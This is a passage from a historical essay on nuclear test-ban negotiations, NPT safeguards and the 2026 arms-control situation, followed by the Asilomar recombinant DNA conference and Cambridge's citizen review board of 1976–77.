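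Lewis Strauss chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, which made America's nuclear bombs and also advised the public on their hazards. He told reporters that the boat must have been well inside the danger zone, though it had been outside. The commission continued to deny that atmospheric tests harmed anyone's health, while its internal studies raised questions about strontium-90, a component of fallout. Strontium-90 has a half-life of about 29 years and behaves chemically like calcium, so it passes from grass to cows, and through their milk into children's bones.

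The chemist Linus Pauling argued that any additional radiation does some harm, so continued testing would cause cancers and genetic defects worldwide. In January 1958 he and his wife, Ava Helen Pauling, gave the United Nations a petition for a test ban signed by more than 9,000 scientists. Edward Teller, who now directed the Livermore weapons laboratory, replied that the testing was about as dangerous to any one person as being an ounce overweight.

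The two claims are compatible. If fallout gave each person a hypothetical one in 100,000 chance of a fatal cancer, few people would have reason to worry for themselves, but 30,000 would die in a world of 3 billion. Nobody could check the true figure by experiment, for the reasons Weinberg later gave. In 2001 an American government study tentatively concluded that fallout from the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States. Those deaths would have been spread over decades in which cancer killed hundreds of thousands of Americans a year, so no one could have detected them by counting cancer deaths.

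At the end of 1958 a committee of scientists and other residents of St. Louis began collecting milk teeth to measure how much strontium-90 children were absorbing. Louise Reiss, a physician, directed the collection. The crown of a milk tooth forms before birth and in the first months of life, and it keeps much of the strontium it takes up then. Parents sent each tooth with a card that recorded when the child was born, where the mother had lived during pregnancy, and how she had fed the baby. A single tooth held too little strontium to measure, so the laboratory pooled teeth of the same type and birth year. By 1970 the committee had about 300,000 teeth.

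Reiss published the first results in *Science* in November 1961. They showed that strontium-90 had risen in children born during the early 1950s. The survey's best-known figure is that children born in 1963 had about 50 times as much as those born in 1950. Children start losing their milk teeth at about six, so this figure could not have been known until the end of the 1960s and cannot have influenced the 1963 treaty. The survey measured exposure, not illness, and 50 times a very small amount may still be small. Even so, it gave parents evidence about their own children that did not come from the Atomic Energy Commission.

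Protest groups used such findings. The National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE), founded in 1957, bought newspaper advertisements against testing. Women Strike for Peace drew an estimated 50,000 women to protests in November 1961.

### What moved Kennedy

Public opinion had already affected American policy under President Eisenhower. In 1954 Eisenhower complained to the National Security Council that "everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers". The pressure on Washington grew when the Soviet Union announced in March 1958 that it was halting its tests. Late that year the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began a moratorium while they negotiated. The Soviet Union broke it in September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin. Kennedy resumed underground tests two weeks later and atmospheric tests the following April.

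In an interview held by the American Archive of Public Broadcasting, *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Jerome Wiesner, 1986*, Kennedy's science adviser recalled that women marched around the White House so often that Kennedy would tell him, "Your ladies are out there again." One wet day Kennedy asked where the fallout went, and Wiesner said that rain washed it out of the sky. Kennedy looked out of the window and asked whether it was coming down there. When Wiesner said it probably was, Kennedy sat rocking in his chair for a long time without speaking.

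Wiesner had wanted a test ban and was recalling events more than twenty years old, but the documents that Burr and Montford collected also show that Kennedy cared how testing looked. After approving the 1962 series, he worried that one explosion in Nevada would produce a mushroom cloud that people could photograph, and he asked for that test to come last. The documents show that he also had another strong motive, to keep more countries, above all China, from getting the bomb.

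Kennedy also faced pressure to test. Wiesner thought he resumed testing more for political than technical reasons, because the armed forces, the weapons laboratories, Congress and the newspapers all demanded it. According to Wiesner, Kennedy toured the country after the treaty was signed and found so much enthusiasm for it that he felt he could have fought harder for a complete ban. Kennedy may have been too hopeful, since the crowds were cheering an agreement that required no inspectors and left the laboratories free to continue. The protesters' clearest success was to make fallout politically damaging, and the treaty addressed that complaint by moving the tests underground.

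### Telling a bomb from an earthquake

An underground nuclear explosion shakes the ground much as a small earthquake does. Distant instruments may detect the shock without identifying its cause, and most of the technical dispute over a test ban was about telling the two apart.

In the summer of 1958, Western and Soviet-bloc experts met in Geneva and agreed that a network of about 170 control posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to 1 kiloton and 90 per cent of underground explosions down to 5 kilotons. American scientists then analysed a new series of underground tests and announced that far more earthquakes than expected would look like explosions. Soviet delegates suspected a trick and refused to discuss the new data. The estimate was in fact too high, because the US Air Force office that tracked foreign tests had greatly overestimated how many small earthquakes occur in the Soviet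 Union. The office's work was so secret that nobody found the mistake for several years.

Opponents of a ban also worked out how a country might cheat. Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, calculated that a bomb exploded in a large enough cavity would transmit much less of its energy to the surrounding rock. By one estimate, a 100-kiloton explosion would then look like a half-kiloton one. Reviewers for the government judged the theory sound but the method impractical, because hiding even 10 kilotons would require a cavity of about a million cubic metres.

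In March 1961, a panel of American specialists under James Fisk, which included Herbert York, advised the new administration on detecting underground nuclear tests. Fisk reported in *Letter from Fisk to McCloy, March 21* that no known method could identify an underground nuclear explosion from its seismic signals alone. The control posts could identify some earthquakes, but every other event remained suspect. Even after six years of construction, the network would leave between 30 and 60 unexplained events a year in the Soviet Union at least as large as a 20-kiloton explosion, or between 130 and 180 if the threshold was lowered to 5 kilotons. The true numbers might be twice or half as large. To determine whether an event was an explosion, inspectors would have to search 200 square kilometres or more, and the panel could not say how often they would succeed.

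### Bargaining over inspections

The negotiators therefore argued about how many suspicious events a year foreign inspectors could visit.

| Date | United States and Britain | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| July 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| May 1961 | 12 to 20 | 3 |
| November 1961 | 12 to 20 | None |
| Early 1963 | 8 to 10 (5 in private) | 2 or 3 |
| July 1963 | No number proposed | None |

A simple calculation shows why the number of inspections seemed important. Suppose that 100 unexplained tremors occur each year and that five of them are secret tests. Inspectors who visit 20 at random have a 68 per cent chance of reaching at least one test site. With eight visits the chance is 35 per cent, and with three it is 14 per cent. If better instruments rule out half the tremors as earthquakes, eight visits give a 60 per cent chance. By 1962 an American research programme called Vela had found that there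 were fewer confusing earthquakes than officials had believed, so a smaller quota would be enough. In practice, spies and satellites would have improved the odds by pointing inspectors to the most likely sites, but inspectors at a test site might still have found nothing.

Wiesner said that most of those involved never expected to carry out any inspections. They wanted the right to inspect so that opponents at home could not claim that the Russians were cheating undetected. He thought five inspections would have been a good compromise but that neither leader would move to that number. According to the documents, however, Kennedy had authorised his negotiator to accept five, and the Soviet side would not go above three.

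Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, regarded the inspectors as spies, with some reason. Eisenhower had spoken privately of placing "qualified observers" inside the Soviet Union, and American officials discussed the intelligence they would gain. Khrushchev later wrote that foreigners would have discovered how weak his country was. Conservative American senators demanded a system that nobody could evade, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep testing to stay ahead. Burr and Montford doubt that agreement on the number of inspections would have produced a treaty.

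### The treaty of 1963 and the tests that followed

Tests in the air, under water and in space caused much less difficulty. According to Fisk's panel, the United States could already use stations outside the Soviet Union to detect and identify a 5-kiloton explosion in the lower atmosphere over that country, with a probability of 60 to 90 per cent. Detection was poorer at high altitudes and over remote oceans, but the panel expected satellites to help. If a treaty left out underground tests, no inspector would have to enter Soviet territory.

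The West had several times offered a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but Khrushchev had usually insisted on a complete ban. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 frightened both leaders, and in June 1963 Kennedy made a conciliatory speech that Khrushchev admired. On 2 July Khrushchev himself proposed a ban limited to the three environments. Negotiators in Moscow finished the text that month, and the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty on 5 August. Jacobson and Stein (1966), in *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians*, regarded it as the first important arms treaty between the Cold War rivals.

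Leaving out underground tests also helped Kennedy at home. The Joint Chiefs accepted the treaty on condition that he kept up a testing programme and improved monitoring of Soviet compliance, and the Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19.

The test ban treaty stopped the fallout from the superpowers' tests, which was a real gain for public health. France and China refused to sign. France exploded about 50 more bombs in the atmosphere, and China, which first tested in 1964, exploded 23. The total number of tests kept rising. Of the roughly 2,000 nuclear explosions since 1945, about 1,500 took place underground, most of them after the treaty. Officials had expected underground testing to be slow and expensive, but Wiesner said it turned out to be more effective than atmospheric testing. By the standard he and York applied in 1964, the treaty had done little about the arms race.

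A complete ban took another 33 years. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids every nuclear explosion and provides for a worldwide monitoring network and on-site inspections. The technical case against a ban had weakened considerably by then, but the US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, partly over verification and partly because senators doubted that the United States could keep its weapons reliable without tests. The technical case has since weakened further. According to a review by the arms control specialist Pierce Corden, a committee of the US National Research Council concluded in 2012 that a country testing in a cavity would have to stay below 1 kiloton to keep the risk of detection to 10 per cent. The treaty takes effect only when 44 listed states have ratified it, and nine of them have not.

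### The non-proliferation bargain

In March 1963 Kennedy said that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. His arms control agency doubted that a test ban would do much to prevent this, but thought it would make other measures easier. The most important of these was the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970.

The NPT divides its members into nuclear-weapon states, which exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, and all others. The nuclear-weapon states are the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. These five promise not to help anyone else acquire nuclear weapons. The other members promise not to make or acquire them, and to accept inspections that check this. In return, they have a right to peaceful nuclear technology. Under Article VI, every member also undertakes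 to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament.

The NPT allows countries without the bomb to keep the plants that the Acheson–Lilienthal consultants had wanted to remove from national control. It depends on inspectors to detect any misuse of those plants, an arrangement the consultants had rejected as too weak.

### How safeguards work

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957 and based in Vienna, carries out the checks, known as safeguards. Each state without nuclear weapons declares all its nuclear material and keeps accounts of it, much as a bank does with money. For each plant and period, inspectors calculate the material unaccounted for:

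missing material = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

IAEA inspectors check a country's records of its nuclear material against their own samples and measurements, and use seals and cameras to check that nobody moves material between visits. The agency aims to detect the loss of a "significant quantity", roughly what a country would need for a first bomb, which is 8 kilograms for plutonium. For plutonium in its most usable forms, it tries to do this within about a month, before a country could turn the material into a weapon.

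No measurement is exact, so the difference between the amount of nuclear material recorded and the amount measured is almost never zero. A plant that processes 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 per cent could be wrong by 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs. Inspectors at large plants therefore rely heavily on seals, cameras and frequent visits.

The larger weakness was that inspectors normally went only where governments had declared material. Iraq belonged to the NPT, and the IAEA inspected it regularly. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors acting for the UN Security Council discovered that Iraq had been secretly enriching uranium for a bomb, partly at Tuwaitha, where the IAEA had been checking declared material. There had been little sign of this in the accounts, because they covered only what Iraq chose to declare.

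In 1997 the IAEA adopted a model agreement called the Additional Protocol. A state that accepts it must also report on uranium mines, on the manufacture of equipment such as centrifuges, and on related research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit undeclared places at 24 hours' notice, and sometimes at two hours' notice. They can also swab surfaces and sample soil or water for traces of secret work. More than 140 states have brought a protocol into force, but doing so is voluntary. Iran stopped applying its protocol in 2021.

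### Results and objections

Nine countries have nuclear weapons, far fewer than Kennedy feared. The NPT recognises five of them as nuclear-weapon states. Of the other four, India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea joined but later left. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them and joined the treaty in 1991. The world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000, and Russia and the United States own nearly 90% of them.

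The non-proliferation treaty probably deserves a substantial share of the credit for the small number of nuclear states and much less for the cuts in warheads, though it is hard to know how much it achieved. Its inspections gave governments a way to show their neighbours that they were not building a bomb. Without inspections, each would have had to guess. But a month before Kennedy's warning, his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, advised him that cost and international pressure would probably deter many of the countries able to build a bomb. American promises to defend West Germany and Japan also gave both less reason to want one. The big cuts in warheads came from agreements between Washington and Moscow and from the end of the Cold War.

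India has always objected that the NPT lets five countries keep nuclear weapons while forbidding them to everyone else. The five could answer that there would have been no treaty if it had required them to disarm first, but the inequality was supposed to be temporary. More than half a century later, all five still have their weapons and none is negotiating to give them up. Article VI, which covers disarmament, sets no deadline or penalty. Many states without nuclear weapons lost patience and in 2017 negotiated a separate treaty that bans the weapons outright, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

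A member can also leave the NPT on three months' notice if "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. The Partial Test Ban Treaty has almost the same clause, which the White House needed to win over the Senate. The NPT's clause allows a country to acquire nuclear technology as a member, then leave and use it for weapons. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

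### Where things stand in 2026

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and allowed each up to 18 on-site inspections a year. Khrushchev and Kennedy's negotiators had failed to agree on less than half that many inspections. The last inspections under New START took place in 2020, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023.

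Moscow offered to keep the main limits for a time, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China (Kommersant, *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). Lewis and Stein's *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026) notes that the two sides reportedly had an informal understanding to do nothing drastic for six months. In late September the Kremlin complained that talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026). At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, the American, Chinese and Russian presidents declared that nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but they set no timetable and announced no arms control talks (Reuters, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026).

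The NPT's members meet about every five years to review it. Their 2026 conference in New York ended on 22 May without an agreed document, the third failure in a row. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the dispute that did most to prevent agreement was over Iran. The United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on nuclear sites under IAEA safeguards. The IAEA's board had found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, so each side could accuse the other of damaging the system. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, concluded that these conferences should not concentrate on regional disputes, which had also caused the failures of 2015 and 2022. The treaty remains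 in force, and members' obligations do not depend on a final document.

The halt to explosive testing has lasted longer than the limits on warheads. The Soviet Union last tested in 1990 and the United States in 1992. Since 1998 only North Korea is known to have tested, most recently in 2017. Because the comprehensive test ban treaty is not in force, the halt depends on each government's restraint, which has become less certain. In October 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. As Lewis and Stein (2025) pointed out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, that department does not test nuclear weapons, and nobody could tell whether Trump meant explosions or missile flights. Russia's envoy in Vienna said in November 2026 that Moscow would respond if the United States or others resumed testing, according to RT's *Ульянов*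 (2026).

In 2026 the United States also accused China of conducting a very small nuclear explosion at its Lop Nur test site in June 2020. In *The CTBT at 30* (2026), Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, an advocacy group, said that data from the treaty's monitoring network and other civilian stations are inconclusive and might not distinguish a small nuclear blast from a chemical explosion or an earthquake. An inspection could help settle the matter, but no country can demand one until the treaty takes effect. In November about 250 experts from more than 60 countries were practising such inspections in Namibia, according to Kommersant's *«Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям»* (2026).

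## Recombinant DNA: the Asilomar conference and the citizens of Cambridge, 1974 to 1977

In 1939 Leo Szilard could not get a handful of physicists to delay publishing their results. In 1974 a group of American biologists asked for a larger sacrifice, that laboratories everywhere stop certain experiments, and as far as anyone knows the laboratories complied.

The experiments used recombinant DNA, which scientists make by cutting a piece of DNA from one organism and joining it to DNA from another. They then put the joined molecule into a living cell, usually the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, which copies it every time the cell divides.

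The choice of bacterium caused much of the worry. *E. coli* lives in the human gut and exchanges genes with other bacteria, including some that cause disease. A laboratory might give it a gene for a toxin or for antibiotic resistance, or DNA from a virus that causes tumours, and a worker might then carry it out of the building in their gut. Unlike a spilled chemical, the escaped bacterium could multiply, and it could pass the gene on to other bacteria.

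### The Berg letter

The alarm began in 1971, when Janet Mertz, a student working under Paul Berg at Stanford University, told a summer course that she planned to put DNA from a monkey virus called SV40 into *E. coli*. SV40 causes tumours in hamsters and had contaminated polio vaccine given to several million people. Robert Pollack, who taught the course, telephoned Berg to object. According to Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, Mertz already had doubts about genetic engineering, and she dropped the project. Berg postponed that part of his research.

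Within two years the technique had become much easier. Researchers in California found an enzyme that cuts DNA so that the loose ends stick to any other DNA cut the same way. In June 1973 Herbert Boyer told a conference how he and Stanley Cohen had used it to join two pieces of bacterial DNA, each with a gene for resistance to a different antibiotic. The participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and the Academy turned to Berg.

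Berg's committee published its answer in *Science* on 26 July 1974. It asked scientists throughout the world to join its members in deferring two kinds of experiment. One would give bacterial strains antibiotic resistance or toxins they did not already have. The other would join DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. The committee also asked scientists to think carefully before linking any animal DNA to bacterial DNA. It asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to set up an advisory committee and write guidelines, and called for an international meeting early in 1975.

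The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the moratorium as universally observed, despite protests from many scientists. Nobody inspected laboratories, so this can only mean that no breach is known. Still, the biologists had advantages that Szilard lacked. The Berg letter had the Academy's backing and was signed by leading researchers whose own work would be delayed. The pause was also short, a meeting to review it was already planned, and no one expected a war to depend on the results.

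Reactions varied. Ephraim Anderson, a British expert on gut infections, wished that the Americans had put their case "less pompously". Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama sent hundreds of colleagues a 16-page memorandum promising to stop his own experiments and arguing for tighter restrictions.

### Who went to Asilomar, and what they left out

The meeting took place from 24 to 27 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) is the fullest account. Fredrickson was director of NIH when it issued its guidelines. Berg chose the guests, about 90 scientists from the United States and 60 from 12 other countries, including five from the Soviet Union. Nearly all were molecular biologists, and a few worked for companies such as Merck and General Electric. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they filed no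 stories until the meeting ended. A few lawyers also spoke.

The organisers kept the agenda to laboratory safety. Robert Sinsheimer, a biologist who took part, complained the same year that the meeting had not explicitly considered the broader social or ethical implications (quoted by the French campaigning site Inf'OGM, 2025). The participants did not discuss commercial issues either, although Stanford had applied for a patent on the basic technique three months earlier. Yi found that Berg already knew of the university's plans.

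Biological weapons were the most surprising omission. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) points out that the treaty banning them took effect on 26 March 1975, a month after the meeting. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had campaigned against such weapons, was not at Asilomar. *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* uses his absence to draw attention to the military threat, which historians have also tended to neglect.

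Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists with members at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), sent an open letter saying that molecular biologists could not regulate recombinant DNA research wisely on their own. The group wanted the moratorium to continue until the public had a say. Someone handed out copies of the letter on the third morning, but the conference did not discuss it.

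### Matching the barrier to the danger

Three working groups had to sort experiments by risk with very little evidence. Some of the experiments needed to find out how dangerous recombinant bacteria were were themselves suspected of being dangerous. Few participants knew much about epidemics. When one group presented its proposals, Anderson asked which of its members had handled organisms that could cause an epidemic, and they admitted that they had too little experience.

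The most useful idea came from Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, England, who championed what he called biological containment. Physical containment relies on cabinets, filters and air locks, and people make mistakes with all of them. Brenner wanted researchers to use bacteria and viruses so weakened that they would die outside the laboratory. A simple calculation shows why the two kinds of barrier work well together:

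expected survivors = N × e × s

where N is the number of bacteria in the culture, e the fraction that escapes and s the fraction of those that can survive outside. A litre of dense culture holds about a million million bacteria. If one in a million escapes, to take an invented figure, a million get out. If only one in 100 million of the weakened strain can survive, the expected number of survivors is 0.01. The weakened strain in an open room would leave 10,000 survivors, and the laboratory with an ordinary strain would leave up to a million.

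On the third evening the lawyers discussed what might happen under negligence and workers' compensation law if someone fell ill. One suggested that the Secretary of Labor might end up making the rules. Fredrickson thinks the lawyers' session did much to make the scientists agree. The organisers stayed up most of the night writing a statement and put it to the meeting the next morning. A large majority accepted Brenner's wording that work should proceed with appropriate safeguards and that "the pause is over". Around lunchtime, Berg asked for a show of hands on the whole statement. Cohen objected that he could not support it without seeing the wording. Four or five people voted against it, including Cohen, James Watson and Joshua Lederberg.

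The final version, printed that June as *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), set out four levels of risk, each with its own level of physical containment. Researchers needed only minimal precautions to join DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature. To work with random fragments of DNA from mammals or birds, they needed a moderately secure laboratory and a weakened host. The participants advised against some work for the time being, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous germs or growing more than ten litres of a culture that might make something harmful.

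### The NIH guidelines and how they were loosened

The new NIH advisory committee met the day after the conference and adopted the statement as interim rules. NIH issued full guidelines on 23 June 1976, which defined four kinds of laboratory.

| Level | What the laboratory needed |
|---|---|
| **P1** | Good ordinary practice on open benches |
| **P2** | Limited access, and safety cabinets for steps that throw up droplets |
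| **P3** | Controlled access, and lower air pressure inside so that air flows inward |
| **P4** | Air locks, showers and a change of clothes, and treatment of waste and air |

There were also three grades of biological containment. EK1 meant K-12, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, in use since the 1920s. EK2 meant a strain so weakened that no more than about one cell in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory, and EK3 meant an EK2 strain that had also passed tests in animals or people. Researchers could sometimes use stronger biological containment to make up for weaker physical containment, or the reverse. For example, they could work with random fragments of DNA from humans or other primates in either a P3 laboratory with an EK3 strain or a P4 laboratory with an EK2 strain.

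NIH could enforce these rules because it funded the research, and a university that ignored them risked losing its grants. Private companies without federal money did not have to follow the rules. Even universities did not always comply. Yi notes that researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, broke the rules in the race to clone the insulin gene.

NIH did not substantially relax its rules until the end of 1978, by which time the evidence had improved. At a meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977, specialists concluded that E. coli K-12 was very unlikely to turn into a dangerous germ. It could not settle in a healthy human gut, and adding a little foreign DNA did not make it infectious. Recombinant bacteria generally competed badly with ordinary ones, and evidence was growing that similar exchanges of DNA happened in nature. Nobody has since traced a public health emergency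 to recombinant DNA research.

This does not make the original caution foolish. Fredrickson argues that a fair judgement of Asilomar should leave out both the accidents that never happened and the benefits that followed, because the participants could not have known about either. They also faced a problem that further research could settle. In the terms of Harvey Brooks's reply to Weinberg, science could not answer in 1975 whether K-12 could become dangerous, but it could soon afterwards. A temporary halt suits that kind of question well, but it would have done much less for Wiesner and York's problem, in which a rival keeps changing the answer.

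### The mayor and the Harvard laboratory

Harvard wanted a P3 laboratory in the middle of Cambridge, Massachusetts, a crowded city it shares with MIT. In February 1976 it placed a notice in the classified section of a local newspaper announcing a public meeting about the building work, without mentioning recombinant DNA. Some of Harvard's biology professors objected to the plan. In June the *Boston Phoenix* ran a cover story on "Biohazards at Harvard", and a secretary showed it to the mayor, Alfred Vellucci.

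Vellucci enjoyed fighting Harvard and had once proposed paving over Harvard Yard for parking. But he also represented people who had long lived beside factories and had little say over them. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) reports that Vellucci suspected his father had died of a disease caught at work. Scheffler argues that Vellucci's lasting contribution was to treat recombinant DNA as a matter of urban public health. Massachusetts cities had broad powers to stop anything that might make their residents ill, so the council did not need NIH's permission to act.

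The council held its first hearing on the day NIH released its guidelines, while protesters outside carried signs reading "No Recombination Without Representation". In a transcript in MIT's *Hypothetical Risk*, Vellucci tells the Harvard delegation to "refrain from using the alphabet", because most people in the room did not know what the abbreviations stood for. He asked whether the experiments would be safer in a P4 laboratory in an empty part of the country. Supporters of the research spoke of a possible cure for cancer. When a Harvard biochemist offered assurances, Vellucci recalled waking up as a boy to find the Charles River full of dead fish. Councillors asked whether the risk was zero, and the scientists could answer only in probabilities.

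At the second hearing, on 7 July, the council voted five to four for a three-month moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976) complained that the moratorium did not cover the supposedly safer experiments, even though these had hardly any physical barriers, and that Harvard had arranged the speakers for both sides. The moratorium had little effect on Harvard, whose new laboratory would not be ready until the following summer, but MIT already had a P3 laboratory and had to wait.

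### A jury of residents

The council also asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to create a Cambridge Experimentation Review Board. In a letter for the City of Cambridge (1976), Sullivan explained why he had rejected the two obvious ways of choosing its members. If he appointed supporters, opponents and some neutral members, the supporters and opponents would spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. If he appointed scientists, he would struggle to find any who had not already made up their minds, and the city was involved only because scientists disagreed.

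He chose residents from different parts of the city instead. They were not drawn by lot, as members of a citizens' assembly are. Cramer's *Sullivan Names Nine Residents To Sit On DNA Review Panel* lists the health commissioner and eight others, including a nun who worked at a Catholic hospital, a structural engineer, a public health nurse and an infectious disease doctor. None of the members did biological research. One member, Sheldon Krimsky of Tufts University, was sympathetic to Science for the People and later wrote a history of the controversy. By the time the board reported, it had eight members and was chaired by Daniel Hayes, a businessman and former mayor.

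Sullivan asked them whether P3 research might harm public health in Cambridge. They could hire consultants, see the laboratory plans and request reports from the universities' safety committees. They studied the NIH guidelines, how to check that researchers obeyed them, and what would happen in an accident such as a fire. They met twice a week for about four months, more than 30 sessions in all, and held public debates between scientists on both sides. Cambridge Day (2026) compares their method to a jury's. The board spoke of a citizens' court, in which the research had to be proved safe "beyond all reasonable doubt".

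No scientist could have met that standard literally, and the board did not insist on it. In a report that reached the council in January 1977, the board unanimously recommended that P3 research go ahead with extra precautions. In *DNA, Eventually*, the *Harvard Crimson* reporter Dalton found that the report had impressed both Meselson, who favoured the research, and the biologist George Wald, who opposed it. Wald said that the members had done a "highly successful job educating" themselves. Vellucci wanted to extend the moratorium by another 90 days, but the council extended it by 30.

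On 7 February Vellucci proposed banning the research completely. When that failed, he voted with the other eight councillors for the board's recommendations, but filed an affidavit recording that he still disagreed. According to Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research*, Barbara Ackermann, who had steered the proposals through, said that if the city stopped scientists from working in their laboratories they would "do it in their basements in Belmont", a nearby suburb.

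### What the residents added

The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) made the NIH guidelines compulsory and added requirements of its own.

| | NIH guidelines, 1976 | Cambridge ordinance, 1977 |
|---|---|---|
| **Who must obey** | Institutions with NIH grants | Everyone doing such work in the city |
| **Work in P3 laboratories** | Strain depends on the experiment | Always EK2 or safer |
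| **Work needing more than P3 and EK2** | Allowed with P4 or EK3 | Forbidden |
| **Outside supervision** | NIH | A city biohazards committee, which can visit laboratories |
| **Penalty** | Loss of funding | $200 a day and possible closure |

Each institution's safety committee also had to include a representative of the technicians and an outsider whom the city approved. Researchers had to test their new organisms for resistance to common antibiotics, try to find out whether the bacteria were living in lab workers' guts, and report unusual illnesses to the health commissioner. If NIH later moved an experiment to a lower level of containment, the city committee had to agree before anyone in Cambridge could use the lower level.

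The technical additions were modest, and Time's *Doomsday* called the standards only slightly stricter than NIH's. Hayes said the board had taken its extra safeguards from other groups' reports. The rule on EK2 strains, for instance, came from a study at the University of Michigan. Meselson thought P3 laboratories with such strains would be safe enough for P4 experiments. Hayes replied that NIH might downgrade some P4 experiments to P3, and that the rule would add caution without causing researchers much trouble.

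Some of them did find it troublesome. David Baltimore, an MIT biologist and one of the organisers of Asilomar, complained to the university's provost that he wanted to do research that NIH allowed and Cambridge did not. The ban on anything above P3 and EK2 ruled out work with random fragments of human DNA, for example. The new health commissioner, Melvin Chalfen, was unsympathetic. He wrote that if suitably safe organisms did not exist, scientists had a motive to create them.

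The most important addition was probably the first row of the table, because federal rules did not cover private companies, which were doing most of this work a few years later. In 1980 Biogen was looking for a laboratory near Harvard and MIT. Scheffler quotes an internal document in which an executive preferred Cambridge, despite its strict rules, because the battle there "has been fought", whereas nearby cities were still uncertain. Another firm, the Genetics Institute, tried Somerville, which had no rules on recombinant DNA, and gave up when residents resisted. *Consensus from Controversy* (Feldman and Lowe, 2008) also argues that the ordinance helped to anchor the industry in Cambridge. The universities must have mattered more, since Biogen only considered the city because of them. But the rules did not drive the industry away, and about 130 companies now hold permits there.

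Enforcement was weaker than the ordinance suggests. In 1978 the city council accidentally repealed the ordinance while passing another one, and by 1979 so many members had left the city's biohazards committee that it could no longer function. Biogen discovered the repeal and helped negotiate a replacement, which the council passed in 1981. In 1982 a Biogen technician poured five gallons of genetically engineered *E. coli* down a sink. The company assured the public that the bacteria were harmless, and its president went out to sample the sewers.

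### Did the scientists keep control?

Many scientists regard Asilomar as a success that other fields should copy. Researchers saw a possible danger before it had hurt anyone, stopped work even though this set back their own careers somewhat, and agreed on rules in less than four days. The article *Trust in Science* notes that some of the same people cited Asilomar when they called for limits on editing human genes.

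Critics object that the scientists chose a question that only they could answer. Sheila Jasanoff and Benjamin Hurlbut, who study the politics of science, argue that once the organisers had reduced the matter to laboratory accidents, the public had nothing to contribute, and scientists could present themselves as the natural people to decide when society should worry. The discussion left out what the technology was for, who would own it and whether people wanted it. Berg later gave this criticism some support when he wrote that researchers had "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology". They largely avoided such restrictions at the national level, where researchers dominated NIH's advisory committee and Congress never passed a law on the subject.

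Berg defended the conference's narrow agenda by saying that gene therapy and similar uses were still far off in 1975, whereas the risky experiments were about to start. That is a reasonable defence for leaving out human genetic engineering, but a poor one for leaving out commerce or weapons, since Stanford had already filed its patent application and governments had just agreed to ban biological weapons. Baltimore had told the meeting that if it could not reach agreement, there was nobody else to turn to. Within two years, the citizens of Cambridge showed that people outside the field could also reach agreement, at least on safety.

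The essay *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, in Issues in Science and Technology, treats Asilomar as a small part of a longer public process, in which residents of Ann Arbor, Princeton, San Diego and other places also worked out their own rules. This seems right about who took part, but the question a panel is given can limit debate as much as the choice of its members, and the Cambridge board did little to widen its question. Sullivan had asked the members about public health, and they wrote that the "philosophical issues" of genetic engineering were beyond the scope of their charge. They did say that the choice between risks and benefits should not belong to "the inner circles of the scientific establishment".

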